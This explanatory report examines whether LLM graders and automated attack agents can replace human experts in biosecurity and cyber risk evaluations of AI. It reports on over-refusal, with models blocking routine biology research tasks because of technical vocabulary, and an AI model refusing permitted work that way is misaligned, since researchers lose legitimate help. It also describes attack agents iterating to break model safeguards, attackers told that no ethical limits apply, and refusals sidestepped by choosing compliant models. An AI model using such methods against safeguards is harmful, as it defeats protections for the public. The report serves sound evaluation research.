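# Automated graders and attack agents in place of experts in biosecurity and cyber evaluations of AI

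## What do experts do in a hazardous-domain evaluation, and why are they scarce?

A hazardous-domain evaluation tests whether an AI model can give someone serious help in causing mass harm. In biology, the harm would come from a weapon made with a pathogen or toxin, and in computer security, from a break-in to systems that many people depend on. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, often with outside help. Amazon (2025), for example, worked with Deloitte to test its Nova models for biological risks and with Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, to test them for radiological and nuclear risks. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio also test models, and ask developers for versions without safety training or filters to see what a model could do if someone bypassed its protections. Governments run evaluations too. The United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute in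 November 2023 to create and run them (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*).

The model under test is called the target model. The results inform decisions about whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules intended to stop it from giving dangerous help. For example, the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 (the document a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks) describes filters that detect cybersecurity requests and hand them to a less capable model. Developers usually tie safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to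 make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can significantly help expert-backed teams pursue new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in that family as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, and gives each the corresponding safeguards.

Much of this depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other sources alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early and unusually well-documented attempt to measure it. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, along with 50 students, and gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those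 without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' version of GPT-4 also did not refuse dangerous questions, so the two figures are not quite comparable. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows the comparison source, which varies between evaluations. OpenAI used the internet, Anthropic uses the tools available in 2023, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's model with Kimi K3, a rival model.

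To score a participant's plan or a model's answer, evaluators need a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale. OpenAI's rubric gave no credit for advanced steps to anyone who had missed a preliminary one, because in a laboratory the early failure would make every later step fail. Anthropic's rubric for a virology protocol has 96 points and 18 "critical failures", any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Whoever writes such a rubric has to know which mistakes are fatal.

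### Four jobs

An expert in these evaluations is a person with professional training in the domain tested. Experts do four jobs, and a machine that could take over one of them might be useless at another.

Experts write the tasks and the rubrics. For the GPT-4 study, specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks covering the stages of an attack and a separate rubric for each. A newer test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), drew on 14 specialists, who wrote the items and reviewed one another's work. In one of its two formats, the target model must accept or refuse a task and pick its reasons from a fixed list. This format still needs expert labour, because a human reviewer must settle which reasons count before a program can do the scoring.

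Experts judge answers. In the GPT-4 study, a virologist with over a decade of experience in assessing threats scored the participants' work without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the scores. A hundred participants doing five tasks produced about 500 answers, each judged on three scales, so the two experts had about 1,500 scores to settle. OpenAI then used a language model as a third check.

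Experts red-team the model, which means they act as adversaries to find out what harm it permits. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers use a version without safeguards to try to develop a catastrophic scenario from first idea to release. They then rated the model's help on a scale of 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan on a scale of 0 to 3. Other red-teamers leave the safeguards on and try to break them, as Anthropic's internal and external testers did with the cyber protections of its later models. In computer security, red-teamers also attack networks, and the experts are working penetration testers.

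Experts also imagine threat pathways, the sequences of steps that could take an attacker from intention to harm. This limits their other three jobs, because they can only grade answers to questions that someone thought to ask. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchy of categories, elements and tasks for attacks with bacteria. It includes target selection and operational secrecy as well as laboratory work, because they think other tests neglect the non-biological parts of an attack.

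Researchers disagree about how far anyone can do this last job in advance. Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. They recommend testing for general capabilities, such as altering which hosts a pathogen can infect, and warn that lists of named pathogens create a false sense of security. Ackerman's group prefers to name real agents because a model may have learned quite different things about a notorious pathogen and its harmless stand-in. The two positions partly overlap, since Ackerman's group also supplies a version of its test with the agent left blank.

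### A worked case: the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The same research group turned its hierarchy into a finished test, and the pilot illustrates what judging answers involves. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) started with more than 7,000 candidate prompts, which they had written with the help of web searches, obtained by red-teaming or taken from existing tests. They removed duplicates and prompts that would not reveal uplift, which left 1,010.

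Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, put the benchmark's prompts to an unnamed open-source model. They took steps to limit refusals, to have as many answers as possible to grade, and the model refused only about 8% of the prompts. The team set aside refusals and obvious nonsense, and fifteen experts graded the remaining 942 answers. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related science, some knew biodefence, and some knew how terrorists and states run covert operations.

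Each expert received roughly 200 to 400 answers and scored every one on five scales:

- accuracy, from 0 to 10;
- completeness, from 0 to 10, meaning whether the detail would suffice to carry out the task;
- novelty, from 0 to 5;
- likelihood of acceptance, from 0 to 100, meaning whether a user would settle for this answer or look elsewhere;
- safety, from 0 to 10, where confusingly 10 is the most dangerous.

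Fifteen experts each rated 200 to 400 answers, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 ratings, or roughly three to six per answer. Each rating has five parts, so the panel entered roughly 15,000 to 30,000 numbers. The paper does not give hours, but at an assumed five minutes an answer, one expert would take 25 hours to rate 300 answers. The software did not help. Three of the experts tried a prototype tool that skipped items, and all three went back to the older one, whose users complained of getting lost in the data.

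Ackerman and colleagues hold that people must do the grading because long, open-ended answers preclude automated grading. A program can mark a multiple-choice test against a key, but they argue that a correct choice shows only that the model knows something, not whether its help would beat a search engine's. Their benchmark therefore asks for free text. It also omits reference answers, which keeps dangerous material out of circulation and out of future training data but leaves a program with no key to check against.

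This is a sound argument against answer keys. It does not apply to a language model that is given the same five scales and scores the reply as an expert would. The paper does not discuss that option, although OpenAI had used a model grader as a back-up to its experts almost two years earlier. "Precludes" is too strong, because the pilot showed only that a simple program could not do the grading. It did not test whether a language model could.

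Anyone who wants to replace the experts will need their scores as the standard, so it matters how the team handled disagreement. For each answer and each scale, the team took the median score. To remove outliers and slips, it then discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale's length from that median (2.5 points on a ten-point scale) and took the median of the rest. A Delphi process, in which experts compare their scores and revise them over several rounds, would have brought real convergence but taken more time and money. According to a footnote, discarding scores changed the medians by less than 2%.

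That is less reassuring than it seems, because medians hardly respond to extreme scores. If three experts score an answer 2, 5 and 9, the rule discards the 2 and the 9, and the median stays at 5 but now rests on one person's score. If four experts are split and give 1, 2, 8 and 9, the median is again 5, but every score is at least 3 points from it, so the rule discards them all. The paper reports neither the number of discarded scores nor any measure of agreement between experts, so a reader cannot tell how often such cases occurred.

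The software assigned answers at random to raters with very different backgrounds, so a lone dissenting score may have come from the only rater who knew the subject. An automated grader that matched the final medians would be reproducing a consensus partly created by the rule for discarding scores.

The target model's answers were rated accurate (7.3 out of 10 on average), rather incomplete (4.8) and not very dangerous (3.4). About 10% of them scored 6 or more on all three scales and 1% scored 8 or more, described in the paper as a fairly low level of risk. Two of the published results contradict each other if they count the same thing. One table has 47.6% of answers scoring 6 or more either on danger or on both accuracy and completeness, while the breakdown by topic has more than 75% in each of the nine categories.

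### Why there are so few experts, and what they cost

Fifteen graders is a large panel for this field, most obviously because the relevant specialisms are narrow. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, was developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the questions in their own sub-areas. That figure partly reflects the test's deliberate difficulty, but it also suggests that a doctorate in virology guarantees little knowledge of any particular procedure. Target models now score much higher, with Anthropic reporting 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. The people available to judge a model's answers may therefore know less than the model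 does about the point in question.

In a small panel, each expert's opinion carries a lot of weight. In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With only three experts, we can't tell whether the third was an outlier or the only one who tested the model's weak points. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably stays below the higher threshold, but objects that this judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts. Reflection's uplift trial had a similar problem. With 20 participants and one major outlier, it produced no statistically significant result. The company still concludes that neither model it compared gives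 novices material help, but a null result from so small a group can't support that conclusion.

Vetting further narrows the pool of experts. OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents to its GPT-4 study, ran criminal background checks and required non-disclosure agreements. The experts worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. These company rules fall short of a government security clearance, but they still exclude foreign specialists and anyone who cannot travel.

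Experts are scarce partly because evaluators deliberately limit how many people see hazardous information. They worry about information hazards, the harm that can follow from spreading certain knowledge. OpenAI gave this as one reason for stopping its study at 100 participants, and pointed out that each repetition, by OpenAI or another developer, would expose a new group. Companies keep their test content private for the same reason, as Pannu and colleagues observe, so developers have to pay specialists to write new rubrics instead of borrowing a rival's.

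Then there is the time. Some published figures:

| Evaluation | People | Time or load per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 uplift study | 50 doctoral biologists, 50 students | Sessions of up to 5 hours; median about 3 |
| Ackerman and colleagues, benchmark pilot | 15 expert graders | About 200–400 answers |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 doctoral-level biologists with the model | Up to 16 hours over 3 days |
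| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenarios | 10 doctoral-level biologists | Up to 16 hours |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, planning exercise | 5 doctoral-level biologists, paired with AI specialists | 16 hours |

Experts' fees are harder to find than their hours. The LessWrong critique estimates that scientists who combine machine learning with biology earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour at Anthropic. At that rate, the 22 biologists who used Mythos Preview in the two trials would have cost between $53,000 and $88,000 if they used all 352 hours allowed. That is a rough guess, since trial participants may well earn less, and it leaves out the control group, the graders, the security and the writing of the rubric. OpenAI called its own study expensive and found little to cut, because most of the cost came from security or from the number of people and the hours each had to spend.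 Some evaluators save money by giving humans a shortened test, but this may make the human results less comparable with the model's, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations.

A large AI company could probably afford these sums, but it might not have the time. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. That is hardly enough time to recruit, vet and brief a panel, let it work and grade the results. Anthropic dealt with this problem by running its red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot of the model. It relied on automated tests to show that the snapshot was about as capable as the finished version, so even the human trials depended on automated evidence for their relevance to the finished model.

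The shortage is worst when a scenario crosses domains. A plausible attack may involve virology, aerosol physics, purchasing and secrecy, and few people can judge more than one of these. Several red-teamers of Mythos Preview found that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1, where users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes and the others carried them forward. A panel that lacks an expert in one field may therefore overrate the model in that field.

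However, a generalist with a strong model may be able to stand in for some of the missing specialists. In the planning exercise with Mythos 5.1, teams used the model to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Still, the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and graders need to be able to catch that kind of omission.

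## How do automated graders and attack agents work?

Evaluators can score an answer without an expert present in several ways, which require different amounts of judgment but all rely on an expert's earlier work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, ranks fully automated scoring first because it lets evaluators test many models. It ranks automated graders second. An automated grader is a language model that scores another model's answer against written criteria. The benchmark's designers would use expert scoring only when neither method works.

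### Ways to score an answer

A deterministic check requires the least judgment because a fixed program does the scoring. In computer security, evaluators can hide a secret string in a system and check whether the target model retrieved it. Some biology questions also have answers simple enough for a program to check. *Scientific Agents* (2026) scored a set of biology problems with fixed rules that accepted synonyms, sets of identifiers and ranges of numbers. The researchers tested the rules on trick answers they had invented, such as a denial or a hedged guess that contained the right word. They had to drop three problems whose answers were large tables and add two synonyms missing from the original answer key. For such a check, an expert must find a question whose answer a program can score, then supply the correct answer, the synonyms and the tolerance.

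A fixed program gives no credit for a near miss. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) applied both a fixed check and rubric-based model graders to 770 runs by AI agents. The graders scored 725 runs above zero, while the fixed check passed far fewer. Runs with very high rubric scores were more likely to pass the check, but smaller differences in rubric score were not a reliable guide to quality. A rubric can therefore detect partial progress, but scores of 50 and 60 are weak evidence that one run is better than the other.

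An expert can also write a reference answer and have a language model decide whether the target model's answer matches it in substance. The grader can then recognize paraphrases that a program would miss. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap models graded exam answers as well as expensive ones when given a rubric, and that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's benefit. Without a rubric, scores rose and graders agreed less, because each grader in effect had to answer the question itself. Evaluators of biological risk can't always use this design, because some benchmarks, such as the one from Ackerman's group, leave out reference answers for safety.

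Evaluators can instead give the grader the question, the answer and a full rubric in one call and ask for a score. The expert writes the criteria and describes what each score means, but the grader weighs the criteria. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, advises against more elaborate prompting unless evidence from the domain supports it. For smaller models or long lists of criteria, it suggests considering a list of separate items and checking it against the single rubric.

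When the grader is called once per rubric item, it considers each criterion separately, so a 20-item rubric takes 20 calls. The expert has to break a good answer into independent points. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires each item to test exactly one thing and not to depend on any other. Laboratory procedures fit this requirement badly because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier RAND study of laboratory instructions, lists the sequence of steps among the unsolved problems of rubric design.

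Many designers restrict each rubric item to yes or no. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between automated graders and people rose by about 20 percentage points when the researchers removed partial credit, which they say added ambiguity. Chance could explain much of the rise, since random guesses agree about half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Items also need testing on the grader that will use them. For *HelpBench* (2026), which covers advice on privacy, safety and security, researchers asked the grader to explain its verdicts and rewrote descriptions that it had interpreted differently than they did. The grader's scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.96 on factual items, but only 0.78 on items about how the advice was delivered.

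A weighted rubric also records how much the expert thinks each point matters. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each professional task. *BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the analysis of microscope images, has 105 yes-or-no items weighted by severity, of which 49 to 75 apply to any one run. Its grader must name the files that support each verdict, and may answer "unknown" if it gives a reason. Other rubrics don't allow good points to make up for bad ones. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a report on an organisation's security settings passes only if it meets all of its 4 to 10 checks. Anthropic's list of critical failures in a virology protocol is based on similar reasoning.

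A language model can also draft the rubric, which saves expert time but can make the test circular. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, used the same model to turn official answers into rubric items, grade responses against them and take the exam as one of 21 contestants. Its designers acknowledge the problem. The model could at least base its rubric on official answers, which an evaluator would not have for questions about an unpublished threat.

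Finally, evaluators can use a panel of graders. *GIM* has five models grade every answer, although three of the five come from Google and may make the same mistakes. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, lets users combine verdicts by weighted score, majority, unanimity or a single vote. The choice of rule strongly affects which answers are flagged. Suppose that each of three graders flags 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If one vote is enough, the panel flags 99% of the dangerous answers and 27% of the harmless ones. If all three must agree, it flags 51% and 0.1%. Someone who understands the risk has to decide whether missing dangerous answers or flagging harmless ones is worse.

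Real panels gain less than this because graders tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper type of grader made mistakes in the same places as the language models it might replace. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard, running one grader several times and passing the answer to a person when the runs disagree. Repeated runs catch unstable verdicts but not a mistake the grader makes every time.

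Some work can't be judged from the final answer alone. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) combines a deterministic check of results with a grading agent that can open the code and files from a run. A single model call that saw only the finished paper would have missed some invented results and attempts to cheat the scoring. An expert still has to specify what the grading agent should look for.

### A harmless question under two designs

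Suppose the question is how to make 500 millilitres of 70% alcohol, for wiping down a laboratory bench, from a bottle of 95% alcohol. The correct method is to measure out 368 millilitres (500 × 70 ÷ 95) and add water up to 500. The target model's answer is to measure out 350 millilitres, add water up to 500, label the bottle and keep it away from flames. The 350 figure is 70% of 500, which doesn't account for the water already in the 95% alcohol, so the mixture comes out at 66.5%.

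For a deterministic check, the expert might accept any volume within 5 millilitres of 368. The program finds 350 and gives the answer zero.

For a weighted rubric with one call per item, the expert might write:

- states the correct volume of 95% alcohol (4 points);
- adds water up to the final volume, not a further 500 millilitres (3 points);
- warns about flames (2 points);
- labels the bottle (1 point).

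The grader returns one no and three yeses, so the answer scores 6 out of 10. With equal weights it would score 7.5. If the expert had made an error in the volume a critical failure, the answer would fail, as it did under the program.

Both designs mark 350 millilitres as wrong, but the error hardly matters for disinfection, because alcohol works well at anything from about 60% to 90%. An expert who considered that use would accept between 316 and 474 millilitres, and then the program would pass the answer and the rubric would give it full marks. The narrow range would be right for an experiment that needed an exact concentration. A grader can apply either tolerance perfectly and still give a misleading score if the expert chose the wrong one for the task.

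### The attack agent's loop

An attack agent plans and carries out attacks by itself. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe the core of the process as propose, evaluate, score and refine. Against a model's safeguards, a typical run goes as follows:

1. A person sets an objective, such as obtaining an answer that the target model should refuse to give.
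2. The agent plans an approach, often from a catalogue of known ones.
3. It sends an attempt to the target model.
4. It reads the response, which may be a refusal, a partial answer or a full one.
5. An embedded grader scores how far the response meets the objective.
6. The agent stores the attempt, the response and the score in its memory.
7. It uses that record to revise the attempt or change the approach, and continues until the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

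Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that graders usually score people's attacks afterwards, whereas an attack agent often uses its scores to choose its next move. They call this one of the sharpest structural differences between human and agent attacks.

A grading mistake made after an attack has ended spoils only one result, but mistakes accumulate when the grader runs inside the attack agent's loop. Suppose the target model's safeguards are perfect, but the grader mistakes 5% of failed attempts for successes. If the errors are independent, an agent that makes up to 20 attempts and stops at the first apparent success will report a false break-in 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Stopping early also prevents the agent from trying other approaches that might have worked.

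Promising answers wrongly marked as refusals are harder to correct than false successes. If the grader marks a promising partial answer as a refusal, the agent drops that approach and spends its remaining attempts elsewhere. An expert who reads the transcripts later can strike out false successes but can't grade attempts that the agent never made. In biology, a grader with little laboratory knowledge may also reward wrong answers that sound fluent, and the agent will then search for the wrong answers that sound most convincing. Cyber evaluations can avoid most of these problems by having the agent find a secret string on a computer network, because the agent either has it or doesn't, but giving credit for partial progress still requires a judge.

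### Three activities called automated red-teaming

The term "red teaming" covers work with quite different aims. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) applies it both to simulated attacks on an organisation's networks and to tests of language models. Evaluators of biological risk also use AI to play a malicious user.

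| Activity | Who or what attacks | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a model's safeguards | An attack agent, against the target model | Someone could get an answer that the developer meant to block |
| Attacking a computer network | The target model itself, acting as the attack agent | The model has the skill to break into such a network |
| Exploring a threat pathway | A person or agent playing a malicious user | The model's help would take such a user further along the pathway |

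Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A target model may give a forbidden answer that is wrong, so its safeguards failed but the user gained nothing. It may also break into a test network when its safeguards are off but refuse to try when a member of the public asks. Srivastava and colleagues warn that even for a single activity, the share of attempts that succeed, which is the usual measure, applies to one session and may not be reproducible in the next.

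*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) is an example of pathway exploration. The researchers wrote prompts for expert characters in biological threat scenarios, put them to five AI systems and scored the answers on a four-level scale of harmfulness, to see whether the answers moved from general science towards practical help. They withheld the prompts for safety. Three of the five systems had also helped substantially with the first drafts, which may have favoured scenarios that those systems could already imagine. *ABC-Bench* suggests linking separate tests so that each covers one stage of an attack, but a person still has to choose the stages.

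### Instructions for people and for agents

Of the works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 describe red-teaming by people and 190 describe automated methods. People usually get an objective, often in a field they know, and rules about what they must not do. In one exercise, security professionals were told to document destructive actions without carrying them out. Agents more often get a required output format and a role, such as "expert", with little explanation of what that expertise is. Many are told that no legal or ethical limits apply, which the researchers think may be necessary to overcome the agent's safety training. People get from 30 minutes to two weeks, while agents get a maximum number of queries or a rule for stopping.

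The researchers then measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, which varied in the harm they named and how precisely they named it. One attacker model produced 100 attacks from each version against five open models, making 22,500 in all. Attacks based on instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the rest. Attacks based on instructions that defined harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the five originals could explain both gaps, because only two contained examples and only two contained definitions.

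The results on the precision of the instructions are stronger evidence, because the researchers varied it deliberately. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% when the instructions named only the general category to 12.5% when they named one specific harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, it fell from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because the specific wording triggered refusals. An evaluator who names the exact biological threat may therefore get a lower, more reassuring success rate than one who asks about physical harm in general. However, the general wording may also have produced milder requests.

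No people took part in the experiment, and all five originals came from exercises for people. The contrast between human and agent instructions therefore comes from reading documents, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same change in wording would affect people and agents alike. It does show that a low success rate depends partly on the instructions, so a report that omits them is hard to interpret.

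### Dreadnode's agent

The security company Dreadnode has built an agent that turns goals written in plain language into attacks. In a case study from May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues used it on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model Meta released in April 2025. A single operator described the goals and wrote no code. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks in pursuit of 68 goals, for a total of 7,727 trials.

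The reported success rate of 85% seems to include 152 attacks that the system itself labelled as refusals. The rate matches the 573 "findings" that the system recorded from 674 attacks, but the researchers classify only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full successes and 20 as partial ones, with 253 refusals. The difference between the 573 findings and the 421 full or partial successes is 152, which is also the number of low-severity findings. Even the lower figure needs human checking, because one model served as both attacker and grader, and the researchers warn that such graders can exaggerate severity.

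The three hours covered only three of the system's more than 45 attack methods. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, a comprehensive assessment takes days, and Dreadnode had not finished its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The case study's goals concerned harmful content and bias, and one serious finding was a job advertisement with gendered language. Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with expert testers.

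Running attacks faster also shifts work to the people who review the results. The system rated 232 findings as critical. At an assumed five minutes each, one person would need 19 hours to check them, more than six times as long as the attacks took. Dreadnode's software lets reviewers correct the grader's labels and then recalculates the totals, but the reviewers need to know enough to spot the errors.

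### When the tools refuse

Attack agents and graders usually run on models that have their own safeguards, which can block an evaluation as if it were a real attack. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of Dreadnode told Help Net Security that the agent organising the tests sometimes refuses for this reason, and that models with strong safety training decline to prepare attacks in sensitive categories. Dreadnode chose its attacker and grader partly to avoid such refusals. Feffer and colleagues' attacker also refused when its reasoning mode was on, so they switched the mode off. Evaluators may have to choose a more compliant tool over a more capable one.

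In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio ran *BioSecBench-Refusal* on 16 combinations of model and agent software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine research tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates on the two sets were closely correlated (0.91), which LatchBio attributes to technical vocabulary that triggers safeguards whether or not the task is dangerous.

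The benchmark's accept-or-refuse format is the closest to a grader's job. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the routine tasks. Two-thirds of those refusals came from the provider's filter, which blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could judge them. If the filter blocked the same share of the 942 answers that Ackerman's experts marked, about 377 would go ungraded. The true figure could be higher or lower because grading is a different task, but a grader's input contains the same kind of vocabulary.

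The missing grades are unlikely to be a random sample. If a filter reacts to technical detail, it will tend to block the most detailed answers, which are often the ones an evaluator most needs to examine. By default, *Autorubric* leaves out any criterion that a grader can't assess and reduces the total accordingly. If refusals are handled this way, the average covers only the answers that the filter let through, which can hide the gap. Counting a refusal as zero would be worse, because it would record a blocked answer as harmless. A developer can switch off its own filters for an evaluation. An outside evaluator needs the provider's permission or a less restricted model, and in either case should report how many answers went ungraded.

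## How is a grader compared with an expert, and how close is close enough?

To test whether a grader can stand in for an expert, evaluators have both score the same answers, then measure how closely the scores match. Dangerous answers are usually rare, so a grader can do well on some measures of agreement without finding any of them.

### Scores on a scale

When both give marks on a scale, the most direct measure is the average gap between them. Normalised mean absolute error expresses that gap as a fraction of the scale's length:

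NMAE = sum of |grader's score − expert's score| ÷ (number of answers × length of scale)

On a scale from 0 to 10, a grader that is off by one point on average has an error of 0.1. This figure doesn't show whether the grader scores too high or too low. A grader that is always one point too high has the same error as one that is a point too high half the time and a point too low the other half, but only the first is easy to correct. The average can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Suppose an expert rates the danger of 95 answers as 1 and of five answers as 9. A grader that gives every answer a 1 has an error of only 0.04, but it misses all five dangerous answers.

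Correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual version is Pearson's coefficient:

r = Σ(g − ḡ)(e − ē) ÷ √[Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

Here g and e are the grader's and the expert's scores for an answer, and ḡ and ē are their averages. A value of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation does not change if the grader scores every answer too high by the same amount. If the expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1 although every score is two points too high. If 6 or more counts as dangerous, the expert finds two dangerous answers and the grader finds three. A high correlation is therefore better evidence that a grader can rank models than that it can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

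### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many evaluations end in a verdict on each answer, dangerous or harmless. Suppose that an expert and a grader judge 1,000 answers, with these invented results:

| | Expert: dangerous | Expert: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Grader doesn't flag it | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, the share of matching verdicts, is (40 + 912) ÷ 1,000, or 95.2%. Sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers that the grader flags, is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. Specificity, the share of harmless answers that it doesn't flag, is 912 ÷ 950, or 96%.

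Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader labels 7.8% of answers dangerous and the expert labels 5% dangerous. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would label an answer dangerous 0.4% of the time (0.078 × 0.05) and harmless 87.6% of the time (0.922 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore about 88%, and kappa is (0.952 − 0.880) ÷ (1 − 0.880), or about 0.60.

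A grader that flagged nothing would agree with the expert on all 950 harmless answers. Its raw agreement would be 95%, almost the same as the first grader's, but its kappa would be 0.

| Grader | Dangerous answers | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example grader | 50 of 1,000 | 95.2% | 0.60 | 80% | 96% | 49% |
| Flags nothing | 50 of 1,000 | 95.0% | 0 | 0% | 100% | No flags |
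| Example grader | 500 of 1,000 | 88.0% | 0.76 | 80% | 96% | 5% |

The last row shows the first grader's results on a set in which half the answers are dangerous. The grader recognises danger exactly as well as before, but its raw agreement falls and its kappa rises. Both figures depend on the mix of answers as well as on the grader, so evaluators can't compare kappas from two tests without knowing what share of the answers in each was dangerous.

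Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common dangerous answers are, so they don't show how many false alarms to expect. In the example, almost half the flags are wrong despite a specificity of 96%, because harmless answers are so numerous. Sensitivity is also estimated only from the dangerous answers. With just 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 80% runs from about 67% to 89%, and adding harmless answers doesn't narrow it.

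### When nearly every answer has the same label

A grader in a real study behaved much like the one that flags nothing. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked AI models to write programs that predict risks, such as the risk that a child will be referred to protective services again. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the programs and their explanations, and one of the two researchers scored a sample by hand. The judge and the researcher agreed on whether the explanation described the program accurately in 102 of 105 responses. But the judge had called every explanation accurate, so it missed all three inaccurate ones, and kappa was 0.

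The same judge had a higher kappa, 0.65, on 45 responses that the researchers selected as unusual or hard to score, although it agreed on a slightly lower share of them (43). The zero is therefore weak evidence that the judge can't recognise an inaccurate explanation. A judge that caught 60% of inaccurate explanations would still miss three in a row about 6% of the time. To measure sensitivity, evaluators need a sample with more of these rare cases, as the harder one apparently had.

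Kappa can be negative even when raters agree on most answers. In *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 paper on extracting legal reasoning, one comparison had 78.6% exact agreement and ratings that never differed by more than one point, but its kappa was −0.11. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, Gemini 3 Flash as judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on improper file reading, a common violation, and roughly zero on two rare ones. Its average over four categories was 0.30, which is too low to represent its performance on the common violation and too high for the rare ones.

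Some researchers therefore replace kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1 among other measures, because AC1 stays high when one label dominates and the raters mostly agree. The same property makes AC1 a poor choice when the rare label is the one that matters. In the 1,000-answer example, both graders get an AC1 of about 0.95, and the grader that flags nothing scores slightly higher.

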